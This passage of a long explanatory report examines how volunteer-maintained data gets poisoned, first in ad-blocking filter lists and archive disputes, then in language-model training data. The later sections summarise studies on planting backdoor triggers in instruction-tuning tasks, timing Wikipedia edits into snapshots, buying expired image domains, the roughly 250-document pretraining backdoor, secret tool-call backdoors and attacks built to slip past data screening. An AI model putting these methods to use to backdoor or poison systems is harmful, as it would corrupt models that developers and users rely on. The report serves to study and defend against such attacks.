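According to the researchers, some advertisers went further and provoked the editors into writing broad exceptions. The code they spread across many websites reacted badly when an ad blocker interfered with it. The editors couldn't find every affected site, so they exempted the code everywhere. Websites could then use the same exemption to show ads.

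Walls, Kilmer and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements*, explain why broad exceptions are hard to review. They studied a separate list that eyeo maintains to let certain ads through in Adblock Plus, in some cases for a fee. Of its 5,936 exceptions, 89% named the websites where they applied, and the rest could take effect on any site. A reviewer can't tell how much one of these broad rules lets through just by reading it, and has to test it on real pages.

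### Is there a known case of a planted rule?

The people who exploited shackvideo.com and the redtube.com exception abused existing rules. A planted rule is different because its contributor intends the error from the start. In a provoked exception, an honest editor writes the rule but an advertiser creates the reason for it. This falls between the other two cases and still counts as poisoning.

Neither Alrizah and colleagues nor Snyder and colleagues report any rule that a hostile contributor planted in EasyList. This is only slightly reassuring, because neither study investigated contributors' motives. Alrizah and colleagues describe the editors' bad rules as unintentional, but an overly broad rule from a saboteur could look exactly like one from a hurried volunteer. In *Adblock Plus filter lists may execute arbitrary code in web pages* (armin.dev, 2019), the programmer Armin Sebastian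 mentions that people have used filter lists for "politically motivated attacks", but he doesn't name a case.

A planted blocking rule would probably be easier to notice than a planted exception. People complain when a website stops working, even if it takes them a month, but someone who sees an unexpected ad may assume the blocker missed it. The advertiser who benefits has no reason to report the gap.

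### Thousands of rules that match nothing

Maintainers who want to recheck old rules must sort through many that rarely do anything. Snyder and colleagues applied the current version of EasyList to 10,000 websites every day for 74 days. Half were the 5,000 most popular sites on the web, and the researchers drew the rest at random from the next 995,000. On each site, their automated browser visited the front page and up to three other pages, making about 3.3 million page visits in total. During these visits, 90.16% of the rules that block requests provided no benefit.

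EasyList had 33,703 such rules in February 2019, so about 30,400 would have been unused at that size. It also had 31,389 rules that hide parts of a page, which the crawl didn't test, and 6,125 exceptions.

The crawl can't show that the idle rules were useless. The browser visited the sites from servers in the United States without logging in, so it may have missed ads that only members or people in other countries see. Some rules may also be idle because they led owners to abandon the blocked ad servers. Alrizah and colleagues found that traffic to 52% of the ad servers they studied disappeared within three days of a listing. If the maintainers delete the rule for an abandoned server, the owner may be able to use that server again.

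But many abandoned domains are unlikely to return. The advertising network PopAds kept changing domains to avoid EasyList, and the list's editors added 8,541 PopAds domains but removed only 38. Snyder and colleagues found that half of the rules that maintainers eventually deleted had been on the list for more than 3.8 years.

These leftovers make a full review almost impossible. The list contained 71,217 rules in February 2019. One person spending a minute on each would need about 30 working weeks to reread them all. During the crawl, the maintainers added an average of 29.8 rules a day. At that rate, the list would gain about 6,200 more before the reviewer finished. About nine in ten of the request-blocking rules the reviewer read would have had no effect in Snyder and colleagues' test.

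Idle rules can also cause new errors. A third of the overblocking that Alrizah and colleagues studied began when a website started using a name that an existing rule matched. So a rule for an ad that vanished years ago can break a new page, and the rule's author may no longer be around to explain its purpose.

uBlock Origin, another popular ad blocker, makes old rules in its own lists easier to find. uBlock Origin's *CONTRIBUTING.md* tells contributors to add new rules at the end of a list and to move an old rule there once someone has confirmed that it is still needed. The rules that have gone longest without a check therefore collect at the top. Each new rule must also carry the number of a public report, which tells a later reviewer why the rule exists and helps her test whether the problem persists.

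Snyder and colleagues propose a shorter list for phones and a faster way to apply the rules on desktop computers. They report that these changes would preserve more than 99% of the blocking. The software could avoid most of the overhead of idle rules even if nobody wanted to take responsibility for deleting them.

### The $rewrite flaw

An ordinary blocking rule can stop a request, and an exception can allow it. In July 2018, Adblock Plus introduced a more powerful option, $rewrite, which let a rule redirect a request to a different address, so the page received different content. The company wanted to give list authors more control over ads that play before online videos.

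The extensions AdBlock and uBlock adopted the option too. uBlock Origin, a separate project from uBlock, had rejected it over security and performance concerns. The extensions that supported the option had more than 100 million active users.

In April 2019, Sebastian showed that a malicious list author could use $rewrite to run code inside some web pages, including Gmail and Google Maps. To prevent misuse, Adblock Plus allowed a rule to redirect requests only within the same website and didn't let it redirect requests that the browser classed as scripts. But some websites fetched some of their own code in a way these restrictions didn't cover.

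Code that runs inside a page can generally read what the page displays and act on the user's behalf. A bad $rewrite rule might therefore have exposed a user's email, whereas a bad blocking rule might make the email site unusable. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw's severity as 8.1 out of 10 in its public record, *CVE-2019-11593*.

Public review of the list might not have revealed such an attack. Sebastian warned that whoever runs a list's server could recognise chosen users by their IP addresses and send a malicious version only to them. The server could soon replace it with a harmless version. The public copy would stay the same, so a reviewer who read every change would find nothing wrong.

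Adblock Plus replied within hours of learning about the problem. In *Potential vulnerability through the URL rewrite filter option*, Dornheim (2019) considered an attack very unlikely because the company vetted the people who wrote the lists it enabled by default and examined those lists regularly. The company had checked the common lists and found no abuse. It still decided to remove the option, and by April 29 all three extensions had released corrected versions.

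Removing the option was better protection than the checks Dornheim described. A vetted author can still lose control of an account or a server, and inspecting public lists doesn't detect a version sent to only a few people. For the same reason, a check of the common lists couldn't support Dornheim's statement that nobody had tried to abuse the option.

Google declined to change its websites and closed Sebastian's report as "Intended Behavior" because it considered the extensions responsible. The attack depended on both the extensions' new power and the way certain websites worked, so either side could have stopped it.

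Adblock Plus kept one harmless use of the option. After a user objected that he needed it to block video ads, Dornheim confirmed that rules could still replace a request with a resource built into the extension. List authors could choose from these resources but couldn't add their own.

### What outside lists may do today

Ad blockers have since given more powers to some lists than to others. In October 2023, Raymond Hill, who created uBlock Origin, added an option that resembles $rewrite but has tighter limits. A rule that uses it can change only the part of an address after the domain, so the request still goes to the same server. uBlock Origin also rejects the rule unless it comes from a trusted source.

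Hill originally treated rules that users added themselves as trusted. Version 1.53.0, released a few weeks later, stopped doing so, and uBlock Origin's release notes also announced a warning against adding rules from untrusted sources. The likely reason is that many people copy the rules they add from strangers on the internet. The software now trusts only the project's own lists by default, according to a change note quoted in gorhill's forum thread *µBlock, a lean and fast blocker* (2014).

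EasyList is therefore an untrusted source in this sense, even though uBlock Origin's README says the extension uses it by default. EasyList's ordinary rules work as before, but they can't use the most powerful options. Someone who took over EasyList could still break websites or let ads through, but would have much less chance of running code in a user's email account.

Users can mark more lists as trusted through an advanced setting. In *My Filters is not a trusted source*, a discussion on the project's GitHub pages, one participant explained how, but warned people not to trust even their own rules unless they know what they are doing. Another asked for an example of what could go wrong. People who can't answer that question are poorly placed to decide which lists should have the extra power.

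Other ad blockers also give some lists more power than others. Some rules call scriptlets, which are small programs that come with the ad blocker and change how a page behaves. AdGuard reserves its most powerful scriptlets for its own lists, rules that users write and lists that users have explicitly installed as trusted. Brave's *adblock resources* describes a separate set of permissions for each list in the Brave browser. One permission covers uBlock Origin's trusted scriptlets, and another covers resources that only Brave's own lists may use.

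Software that merges several lists must also preserve these permissions. uBlock Origin Lite, a version of uBlock Origin for browsers with stricter extension rules, combines lists from different sources into one. In June 2023, Hill added internal markers that record which parts of the combined list are trusted. Without them, the software couldn't determine whether a powerful rule came from the project or from an outsider.

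The restrictions also make the trusted lists a more attractive target. uBlock Origin's collection of lists, *uAssets*, welcomes any contributor and gives proven contributors permission to make changes themselves. A patient attacker could try to earn that permission. The requirement to link each rule to a public report would help others notice a suspicious change only if they looked.

Limits on powerful options wouldn't have prevented the abuse of shackvideo.com or redtube.com, because ordinary exceptions were enough. Ad blockers address this problem mainly with written standards. AdGuard's filter policy requires exceptions to be as specific as possible, and Adblock Plus' *Recommended filter list requirements* rule out extremely generic filters. The redtube.com exception would have failed AdGuard's standard because one extra character would have made it safer. The shackvideo.com exception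 might have passed, because a rule that names exactly the right domain can still become wrong when the domain changes hands.

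## AdGuard and archive.today: a blocking demand from a doubtful complainant

People can also get an entry onto a blocklist by threatening those who run it. In autumn 2025, a little-known French group demanded that the ad-blocking company AdGuard block archive.today, a website that saves copies of web pages. AdGuard gave in at first, then investigated the group and found good reasons to distrust it. A few months later, Wikipedia's editors found good reasons to distrust archive.today too.

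The archive has existed since 2012. Anyone can submit a web page's address, and the site saves a copy that stays available if the original disappears. Many people also use it to read newspaper articles without paying. By its own count, it had saved about 500 million pages by 2021. Its operator is anonymous, and in October 2025 the FBI ordered the company that registers its domain to hand over information about the owner.

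### The demand and the block

AdGuard DNS resolves domain names for its users, except those on its blocklists. According to CyberInsider, the Web Abuse Association Defense (WAAD) first wrote to AdGuard in late October. AdGuard's *Behind the complaints*, published on November 13, describes the correspondence. WAAD wanted AdGuard to block archive.today and its alternative domains, claiming that the site's operator had refused since 2023 to remove child sexual abuse material. AdGuard thought the demand strange because it doesn't host any of the archive's pages. WAAD then sent several messages that AdGuard describes as direct threats.

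A DNS block was also a poor remedy for illegal material on particular pages. A DNS lookup contains a site's domain but not the address of the page, so AdGuard could not block those pages without blocking the whole archive. The pages would still have been available to anyone using a different DNS service.

AdGuard blocked the archive anyway. Its November post leaves this out, but Andrey Meshkov, the company's chief technology officer, discussed the block on GitHub. A thread on the Privacy Guides forum, *Adguard DNS is blocking archive.today due to legal requests from the EU*, reproduces his comments. He wrote that the site "hosts child porn and refuses to remove it when notified". He planned to restrict the block to certain countries later, so it apparently applied everywhere at first. Google's DNS service and two others didn't seem to be blocking the site. Meshkov later said the material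 was gone and AdGuard was about to unblock the domains. The exact dates are unclear, but the block probably lasted a few weeks at most.

In his first comment, Meshkov repeated WAAD's accusation as fact, and some readers of the November post criticised him for it. He answered them on Hacker News, in a discussion copied on the site frontpage. He wrote that he had tried not to share too many details while the company was still investigating, and that its lawyers had basically advised it to block archive.today at once or risk jail. The risk would have been the same even if the complainant was disreputable or hiding its identity.

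### What AdGuard checked

AdGuard asked archive.today whether it could remove the material and whether it had refused to do so before. The operator replied within hours, promised to remove the pages and said nobody had reported those addresses before. AdGuard confirmed the pages were gone.

WAAD had therefore been right that the archive held illegal material, and a single email from AdGuard got it removed. But AdGuard had only the operator's word that there had been no earlier reports. A Hacker News commenter suggested that the operator might ignore most complaints, and might have answered this one because AdGuard could cut the site off from many readers.

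AdGuard then looked into WAAD. The association had registered in February or March 2025, around the time its website appeared. Its X account dated from August and had four followers. The website mentioned Europol and other well-known agencies but gave no evidence that the association worked with them. AdGuard also learned that people can apparently register a French association online without proving who they are.

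The most telling check was of the documents WAAD had sent as evidence. These were formal records of what a web page showed at a given time, of the kind French bailiffs produce. WAAD said its correspondence with the archive had begun with such a record in 2023, but the records it sent were timestamped August 2025.

AdGuard concluded that WAAD's account didn't fit the dates. That is a fair reason for suspicion but doesn't prove the account was false. WAAD's founder could have written to the archive before registering the association, and an older record might exist. But WAAD had given AdGuard no evidence of a refusal in 2023, although the alleged refusal was its main argument for blocking the entire site.

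The archive's operator hinted at a campaign of complaints by supposedly French organisations and passed on an example, which appeared to come from a real lawyer. AdGuard found that somebody had registered a domain containing the lawyer's surname, used it to send email and redirected its visitors to the lawyer's real website. The company inferred that the sender was an impostor and contacted the lawyer, who hadn't replied by the time it published its findings. Both complaints cited the same French law, but AdGuard found no proof that they had the same author.

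AdGuard couldn't find out who was behind WAAD, which had hidden its domain registration and used an encrypted email service. AdGuard called the timing of the FBI investigation suspicious but said it couldn't confirm a connection. On Hacker News, some people blamed publishers who were losing subscription income. Others suspected that somebody had submitted illegal pages to the archive in order to report them. This is possible in principle, because the archive saves what its users submit, but nobody produced evidence for either theory.

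### The law behind the threat

WAAD's threats were effective because of the LCEN, a French law on the digital economy. AdGuard's lawyers told it that Article 6-I-7 might require it to respond to such a notice and block the content, at least for users in France. An intermediary can have good reason to block a site before checking the complaint, because it risks prosecution if it ignores a valid notice but mostly risks annoying its users if it blocks a lawful site.

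AdGuard argues that a court should make these decisions. The usual objection is that people can go on sharing abuse material while a court deliberates. That is a strong reason to delete the material quickly, as archive.today did within hours of AdGuard's email, but a much weaker reason for a DNS block, which would have left the material on the site.

Actu Alt Plus' *L’Espagne coupe Archive.today sans passer par un procès* (2026) reports that a commission of Spain's culture ministry had archive.today blocked in 2026 without a trial. The article contrasts this with France, where it says a judge has to be involved first. AdGuard's experience suggests, however, that a private group can sometimes get a site blocked under French law without a judge or a ministry.

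The LCEN also punishes false reports. Anyone who tries to have content removed by presenting it as illegal, knowing that it is not, faces a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. The police have to identify the sender first, and WAAD had made that difficult. The material WAAD reported really was illegal, so on the wording that AdGuard quotes, a complainant who lied only about having been refused earlier might not have committed this offence. AdGuard still saw signs of criminal behaviour and announced that it would file a complaint with the French police.

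### The archive's attack on a blogger

In August 2023, the Finnish blogger Jani Patokallio published a post about who might run archive.today and how they paid for it. Tom's Hardware's *Notorious 'Archive Today' website allegedly leads bizarre DDoS campaign against security blogger* describes the post as mostly positive, and the post suggested donating to the archive. News of the FBI investigation later drew new attention to the post. On January 8, 2026, somebody sent a privacy complaint about it, using the name of a real person who had nothing to do with the dispute. The blog's hosting company rejected the complaint after hearing from Patokallio.

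From about January 11, archive.today used its visitors' browsers to run a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack on the blog, an attempt to overload it with requests from many computers. The operator had hidden a short program in the page where visitors prove that they are human. According to heise online's *Archive.today*, the program made each visitor's browser send the blog a request every 300 milliseconds, so 1,000 people on the page at once would generate more than 3,000 requests a second. The blog stayed online, and the attack cost Patokallio nothing because he paid a flat fee for hosting.

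Patokallio reported that ad blockers such as uBlock Origin were stopping the attack by removing the hidden program. Their users could still read the archive without taking part in the attack, so this response was far narrower than AdGuard's block of the whole domain.

### Wikipedia's decision

Wikipedia faced a harder choice because its articles used the archive's copies as evidence. The English edition had about 695,000 links to archive.today on some 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. Many of these links lead to copies of sources whose original pages have disappeared. During the debate, editors estimated that about 15% of the links were irreplaceable, which would be roughly 104,000.

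The formal discussion opened on February 7. Mitchsavl (2026) reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* that more than 200 editors took part. Those who wanted a ban argued that Wikipedia shouldn't send readers to a site that used their computers in an attack. Their opponents mainly feared losing sources. Some editors looked for a compromise in which Wikipedia would copy the archived pages and remove the program code from them.

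That compromise would have protected readers from the attack, but it depended on the archived text being genuine. On February 18, evidence emerged that the operator had altered some saved pages, putting Patokallio's name in place of an alias the operator had used. The operator soon reversed the changes. Two days later, the discussion closed with a consensus to stop using archive.today, remove the existing links and eventually add the site to Wikipedia's spam blacklist, which stops editors from adding links to listed domains. According to TechRadar's *Wikipedia blacklists Archive.today after alleged DDoS attack*, the closing statement cited both the attack and the altered pages.

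One editor later objected that the discussion had closed within hours of the report of tampering and that a single case, in unusual circumstances, didn't show that the operator altered pages in general. Mitchsavl replied that the operator had a history of misconduct, including the unapproved bot that had added links to the archive and led Wikipedia to ban the site from 2013 to 2016. A few days earlier, in reply to another editor, Mitchsavl had asked how anyone could trust an operator who changed pages during a quarrel not to change many more. Trust matters more for an archive than for most websites because readers can't check the copy against the original once the original is gone.

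The other Wikimedia projects took longer to ban the site. An administrator first refused to ban it on all of them, because the English edition's decision wasn't a sufficient basis for a ban affecting so many others. The attack ended in early June, according to *archive.yesterday*, Patokallio's Gyrovague post about the aftermath. Around June 11, the archive began to redirect visitors from Wikipedia to an Iranian newspaper. Wikimedia banned the archive on all its projects on June 15.

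Several people have since called for a replacement. Legoktm's *Proposal for a dedicated archive site for Wikipedia* (2026) would have editors upload copies of pages under their own Wikipedia accounts. Someone could still falsify a page, but others could trace it to the account responsible.

### A suspect complaint against a suspect site

Blocklist maintainers have to check an accusation and the accuser separately. AdGuard had good reasons to doubt WAAD, but none of them was evidence that archive.today was harmless. The attack on Patokallio also doesn't support WAAD's claim that the archive had been refusing to remove abuse material since 2023.

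The events of 2026 make some of AdGuard's evidence less reliable. The company itself checked that the pages were gone and that WAAD's documents dated from August 2025, so those findings don't depend on the operator's honesty. But the operator was the only source for the claim that nobody had reported the pages before, and for the complaint in the lawyer's name. Wikipedia's editors later caught the operator altering documents, and Patokallio suspects the operator of using a stranger's identity for the privacy complaint against his blog. None of this shows that the operator forged the lawyer's email, but AdGuard couldn't rely on that email without an answer from the lawyer.

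### A false attorney general and a real company

The supposed sender's answer settled a similar case at Cloudflare, which passes traffic between websites and their visitors. Cloudflare's *The Curious Case of the Garden State Imposter* (2019) describes a complaint in the name of New Jersey's attorney general. The sender demanded that Cloudflare delete files for 3D-printed guns within 24 hours and threatened to press charges. Cloudflare wasn't hosting the files. It forwarded the complaint, as it does with most content complaints, and took no other action.

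The website's operator and several others then sued New Jersey over the complaint, which prompted Cloudflare to look at it more closely. The sender had used the general complaint form instead of the law enforcement channel, and the message came from an IP address in Slovakia. The contact address was real, but New Jersey used it to receive tips from the public. The attorney general's office confirmed in court that the complaint was fake. Cloudflare found other fake reports from the same IP address and blocked it, but never learned who had sent them.

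The site stayed online because Cloudflare was cautious, but Cloudflare also forwarded an unchecked complaint, which helped start a lawsuit against a state that hadn't written it. Calling the attorney general's office on a published number would probably have revealed sooner that the complaint was fake. WAAD had no established office to call, which is one reason AdGuard had to rely on registration dates and timestamps.

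A genuine complainant can also use pressure. In July 2017, EasyList added functionalclam.com, a domain belonging to Admiral. Plagiarism Today explains that Admiral's software used the domain to detect people with ad blockers, often so that a website could lock them out until they allowed its ads. A new GitHub account called "dmcahelper" asked EasyList to remove the domain and, according to AdGuard's *Ad blocking is under attack*, threatened "file or repository disruption". EasyList's maintainers didn't take the threat seriously.

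On August 1, Admiral sent a formal notice to GitHub, which hosts EasyList. An ordinary notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the American law on online copyright, asks a host to remove a copy of someone's work, but EasyList contained no such copy. Techdirt's *How The DMCA's Digital Locks Provision Allowed A Company To Delete A URL From Adblock Lists* (2017) explains that Admiral instead relied on section 1201 of the law, which forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted material. In the notice, filed as LevenLabs (2017), the company argued that listing its domain was an attempt to bypass such a lock.

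After receiving a DMCA notice, GitHub, which hosts EasyList, contacted the list's maintainers, who deleted the rule on August 10. IBTimes UK's *Ad blocking 'under attack' after DMCA notice used to unfilter website domain* quotes their explanation, "Removed due to DMCA takedown request". They deleted it without a court ruling on whether one line in a filter list can break a digital lock. Volunteers who depend on a single host have little reason to risk the whole list over one domain.

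The rule may not have belonged on EasyList anyway. Admiral quotes a comment from the EasyList side saying that a domain used for warnings about ad blockers should come off the list even without a legal notice. If that was the policy, the maintainers could have cited it and removed the domain when "dmcahelper" first asked.

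## Volunteer-written training tasks and Wikipedia text in language models

Once a language model has learned from a bad contribution, its developers can't undo it with a single edit, the way EasyList's maintainers could restore the rule they deleted after Admiral's notice. Two studies from 2023 and one from 2025 examined how outsiders could get harmful text into a model's training data and how little of it they would need.

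### Planted examples in a collection of tasks

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it copied from the web. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples that show how it should respond. One such set, Super-NaturalInstructions, contains hundreds of tasks with instructions and sample answers, and the academics who run it encourage anyone to submit more tasks.

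In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested what a malicious volunteer could do to a model fine-tuned on volunteer-written tasks. They used ten sets of about 500 examples each. Half the sets were for judging whether a text was favourable, and half for judging whether it was toxic. The researchers planted examples in five of the sets to create a backdoor. It was meant to make the model give a favourable verdict, such as "not toxic", whenever a text contained a phrase of the attacker's choice.

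They then tested the model on 13 tasks it had never seen, most of which involved recognising hate speech and other abuse. Every test text contained the phrase, and the correct label was always unfavourable. With 100 falsely labelled examples, about 2% of the training data, the model got 92.8% of these texts wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary text didn't change.

Checking the labels would have reduced the damage but not prevented it, because the check would not catch harmful examples that were correctly labelled. When all 100 planted examples had correct labels, the model still got 55.6% of the test texts wrong, and with 400 such examples it got 77.6% wrong. The attacks on SpamBayes also worked with correctly labelled messages.

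In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make the model produce nonsense on any kind of task. A fixed number of planted examples did more damage when spread over more tasks. With 756 planted examples in just two tasks, the model's scores fell by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost on the same test. Scores fell by 43 to 46 points when the same number was spread over 36 tasks. Each of those tasks contained only about 21 planted examples, so reviewers who each handled one task would have seen little of the attack.

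### What the defences cost

Wan and colleagues noticed that the model learned the planted examples more slowly than the clean ones, so early in fine-tuning its error, or loss, was still high on many planted examples. They trained a model for two passes through the data, deleted the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss and trained a new model on the rest. This removed half of the planted examples. In a set of about 5,000, it would mean deleting some 315 examples, 50 of them planted and 265 clean.

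They also tried stopping training after two passes instead of ten, and training with steps a tenth of the usual size. The table compares how these defences performed against the attack with 100 false labels.

| Defence | Wrong verdicts on texts with the phrase | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | none |
| Delete high-loss examples and retrain | 35.2% | 3.0% |
| Stop after two passes | 21.4% | 4.5% |
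| Use smaller training steps | 29.9% | 8.0% |

Stopping training early gave the best protection, but the model still got more than a fifth of the texts wrong. Developers would also have to accept the lower accuracy permanently, without knowing whether anyone had attacked them.

The filter worked better if the researchers ranked the examples before any fine-tuning. They would then have had to delete 22.4% of the data to remove half of the planted examples. After six passes, the model had learned the planted examples so well that removing half of them would have meant deleting 53.2% of the data.

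*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) showed that the filter can fail completely against a different attack, in which examples were planted in standard tests for language models and in training data offered to improve scores on them. After two passes, the model had a lower loss on the planted examples than on clean ones. The filter therefore ranked clean examples as more suspicious almost every time, with an AUC of 0.029 on one task and 0.000 on two others, where guessing would score 0.5. Reversing the ranking would have caught these planted examples but missed those in Wan and colleagues' experiment.

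### Wikipedia edits that survive in a snapshot

Wikipedia's volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes. But Wikipedia forbids developers to crawl the live site, so they train models on downloaded snapshots, which are copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikimedia publishes at regular intervals. If the snapshot program copies an article between a bad edit and its reversal, the bad version stays in that snapshot permanently.

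In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) investigated whether an attacker could time malicious Wikipedia edits so that a snapshot captured them before editors undid them. An edit made at a random time would probably be undone before the next snapshot. However, the snapshot program worked through the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an outsider could estimate when it would reach a given article. The researchers combined such estimates with 18 months of records of how quickly editors had undone bad changes, and calculated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot.

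The researchers estimated the 6.5% figure from past records and made no edits themselves. They don't expect anyone to reach it, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks the addresses of vandals. They also chose the best timing with hindsight. But they assumed only one attempt per article, and a persistent attacker could try again. For 35 other language editions, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of these were more exposed than the English edition. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict.

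The researchers proposed two fixes. Wikimedia could copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't tell when a particular article's turn would come. If editors need an average time Δ to undo a bad edit and the snapshot takes a time *T*, the share of articles protected is roughly

1 − Δ / *T*

With Δ at 2.5 hours and *T* at 24 hours, this comes to about 90%. However, the time editors took to undo bad edits varied widely around the average. They undid half within five minutes, but about a tenth lasted longer than a day. An attacker who chose neglected articles would therefore do better than the formula's estimate.

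The other fix is to delay each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Extending the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Only trusted editors' corrections should count, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good text. Neither fix helps against a false statement that nobody notices. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before Carlini and colleagues published their findings.

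Carlini and colleagues also studied image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. Users have to download the images from the original sites, and some of those sites' domains have since expired. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in one collection of 400 million. The same weakness let advertisers exploit EasyList's exception for shackvideo.com. The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned two of the datasets this way and found none. The closest case was a speculator who had bought a domain and was showing an advertisement in place of its images.

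Dataset makers can prevent such substitutions by publishing a hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes. The makers of six of the datasets began doing this after the researchers contacted them. But a hash also changes when a website resizes or compresses an image for legitimate reasons. In one older dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched their original hashes, so a strict check would have discarded most of the usable images.

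### About 250 documents for models of very different sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that an attacker must control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. If that were true, the largest models would be the hardest to poison, because they learn from the most text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to each model's training data.

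The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a feature chosen by the attacker, and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the output's perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size tested.

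The smallest model learned from about 12 billion tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes, and the largest from about 260 billion. The planted documents contained an average of 1,680 tokens:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 planted tokens

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035%

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

Poisoning the largest model took the same number of documents as poisoning the smallest. If success had depended on the percentage of poisoned documents in the training data, the largest model would have required about 5,400. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

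Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. In one experiment, they took a partly trained model and trained it further to switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse. When they varied the amount of ordinary fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of planted examples still largely determined whether the attack worked.

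*SilentCall* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for AI agents, based on 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make a model secretly call tools. The number of planted examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, while their share of the data had no consistent relationship with success. Near the minimum number, the result depended on the run's random starting conditions. The model's training loss did not show whether the backdoor had taken hold.

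### Why reviewers should count examples

A percentage can make a large dataset look safer than it is. Suppose 250 planted examples are enough to poison a model, and a reviewer reads a random sample of *n* examples from a dataset of *N*. The chance that the sample contains at least one planted example is approximately

1 − (1 − 250 / *N*)^*n*

| | Smaller dataset | Larger dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in total | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
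| Planted examples | 250 | 250 |
| Planted share | 2.5% | 0.025% |
| Chance of finding one in a sample of 100 | 92% | 2.5% |
| Sample needed for a 92% chance | 100 | about 10,000 |

The attacker does the same amount of work in both cases, but the reviewer of the larger dataset has to read a hundred times as much. The reviewer also has to recognise the planted example, which is difficult if its label is correct.

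Limits on each contributor's share of the data have the same problem. If a project accepts up to 1% of its data from any one person, an attacker can add only 100 examples to the smaller dataset, fewer than the 250 needed, but can add 10,000 to the larger one, 40 times the number needed. A fixed limit of 100 examples per person wouldn't loosen as the dataset grew, although an attacker could still get around it with several accounts.

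### Why the number may differ for safety classifiers

The figure of 250 comes from models that learned to write gibberish, but a safety classifier does a different job. Its developers usually start with a model that has already learned language and fine-tune it on far fewer examples, often making several passes over them. An attacker also has a smaller goal, which is to get certain inputs mislabeled. Wan and colleagues' experiment is closer to this situation, and 100 poisoned examples were enough in it.

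Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that, under certain conditions, even a single planted example is very likely to create a backdoor in a linear classifier or a simple neural network. Some safety filters are models of this kind. The proof doesn't cover large language models, and a project might exclude the necessary example by limiting what contributors can submit.

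The number could also be higher. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do after pretraining. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour. They also warn that more complex behaviours may require more examples. Experiments that poison jailbreak classifiers directly are therefore better evidence about those classifiers than any calculation based on the figure of 250.

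### When clean data makes the backdoor stronger

Extra clean data can make an attack work instead of diluting it, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 planted examples, and its behaviour didn't change. When they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered in German on 72% of the prompts that contained the chosen feature and on none of the prompts that didn't. Longer training on the planted examples alone had no such effect.

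The researchers' explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every example contains the feature, the data doesn't show whether the unusual behaviour is tied to the feature or to the task in general. Clean examples show the same task without the feature or the behaviour, so the model learns to link the behaviour to the feature.

The same thing happened in a small classifier that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers trained it on 500 mislabelled images with a chosen feature, along with correctly labelled images of other digits. It misread 9.8% of the test images with the feature. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits they had tampered with, it misread 60.5%. Images without the feature were almost unaffected.

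A maintainer who received a large batch from a new contributor might train a test model on that batch alone and find nothing wrong. The batch could still create a backdoor in the real model, because the rest of the dataset supplies the contrasting examples. A better test would mix the batch with existing data, though the tester would still have to guess which inputs to try.

Clean data can also help an attacker hide. In the *SilentCall* experiments, it kept the model from misbehaving when the attacker's chosen feature was absent. A model trained with too little clean data was easy to catch, even for a tester who didn't know the feature. However, Clarke and colleagues found that an attack needs a minimum number of planted examples no matter how much clean data there is, so limits on individual contributors remain useful.

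### Attackers who know the screening

Many projects could screen their data automatically for examples that look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common methods. Some measure how far an example lies from the average of its class or from its nearest neighbours. Another trains a model and discards the examples it fits badly.

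The screening methods worked against existing attacks, whose designers hadn't considered them. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks to get past the screening. One method detects examples that have no close neighbours, so they planted similar examples in groups. For other methods, they calculated which examples would do the most damage without being removed. With planted data equal to 3% of the clean data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

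These attackers had major advantages because they knew the clean training data, the training method and the test set, and the classifiers were simple linear ones. Still, volunteer projects often publish their data and acceptance checks, so a contributor may know much of this. The attacks aimed to increase errors in general, which is easier to notice than a backdoor. A human reader might also have spotted some of the planted examples, because the researchers only required them to pass automatic checks.

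Automatic screening has continued to struggle with plausible text. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of filters on 100 planted examples among 5,040 ordinary ones from a set of mathematics problems. Most versions of the filters found none of the planted examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, on a scale where 1 means a filter finds every planted example and flags nothing else. It missed most of them even though the researchers had set it to flag 2% of the data, the true planted share, which a real defender wouldn't know.

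### Cleaning from a few verified examples

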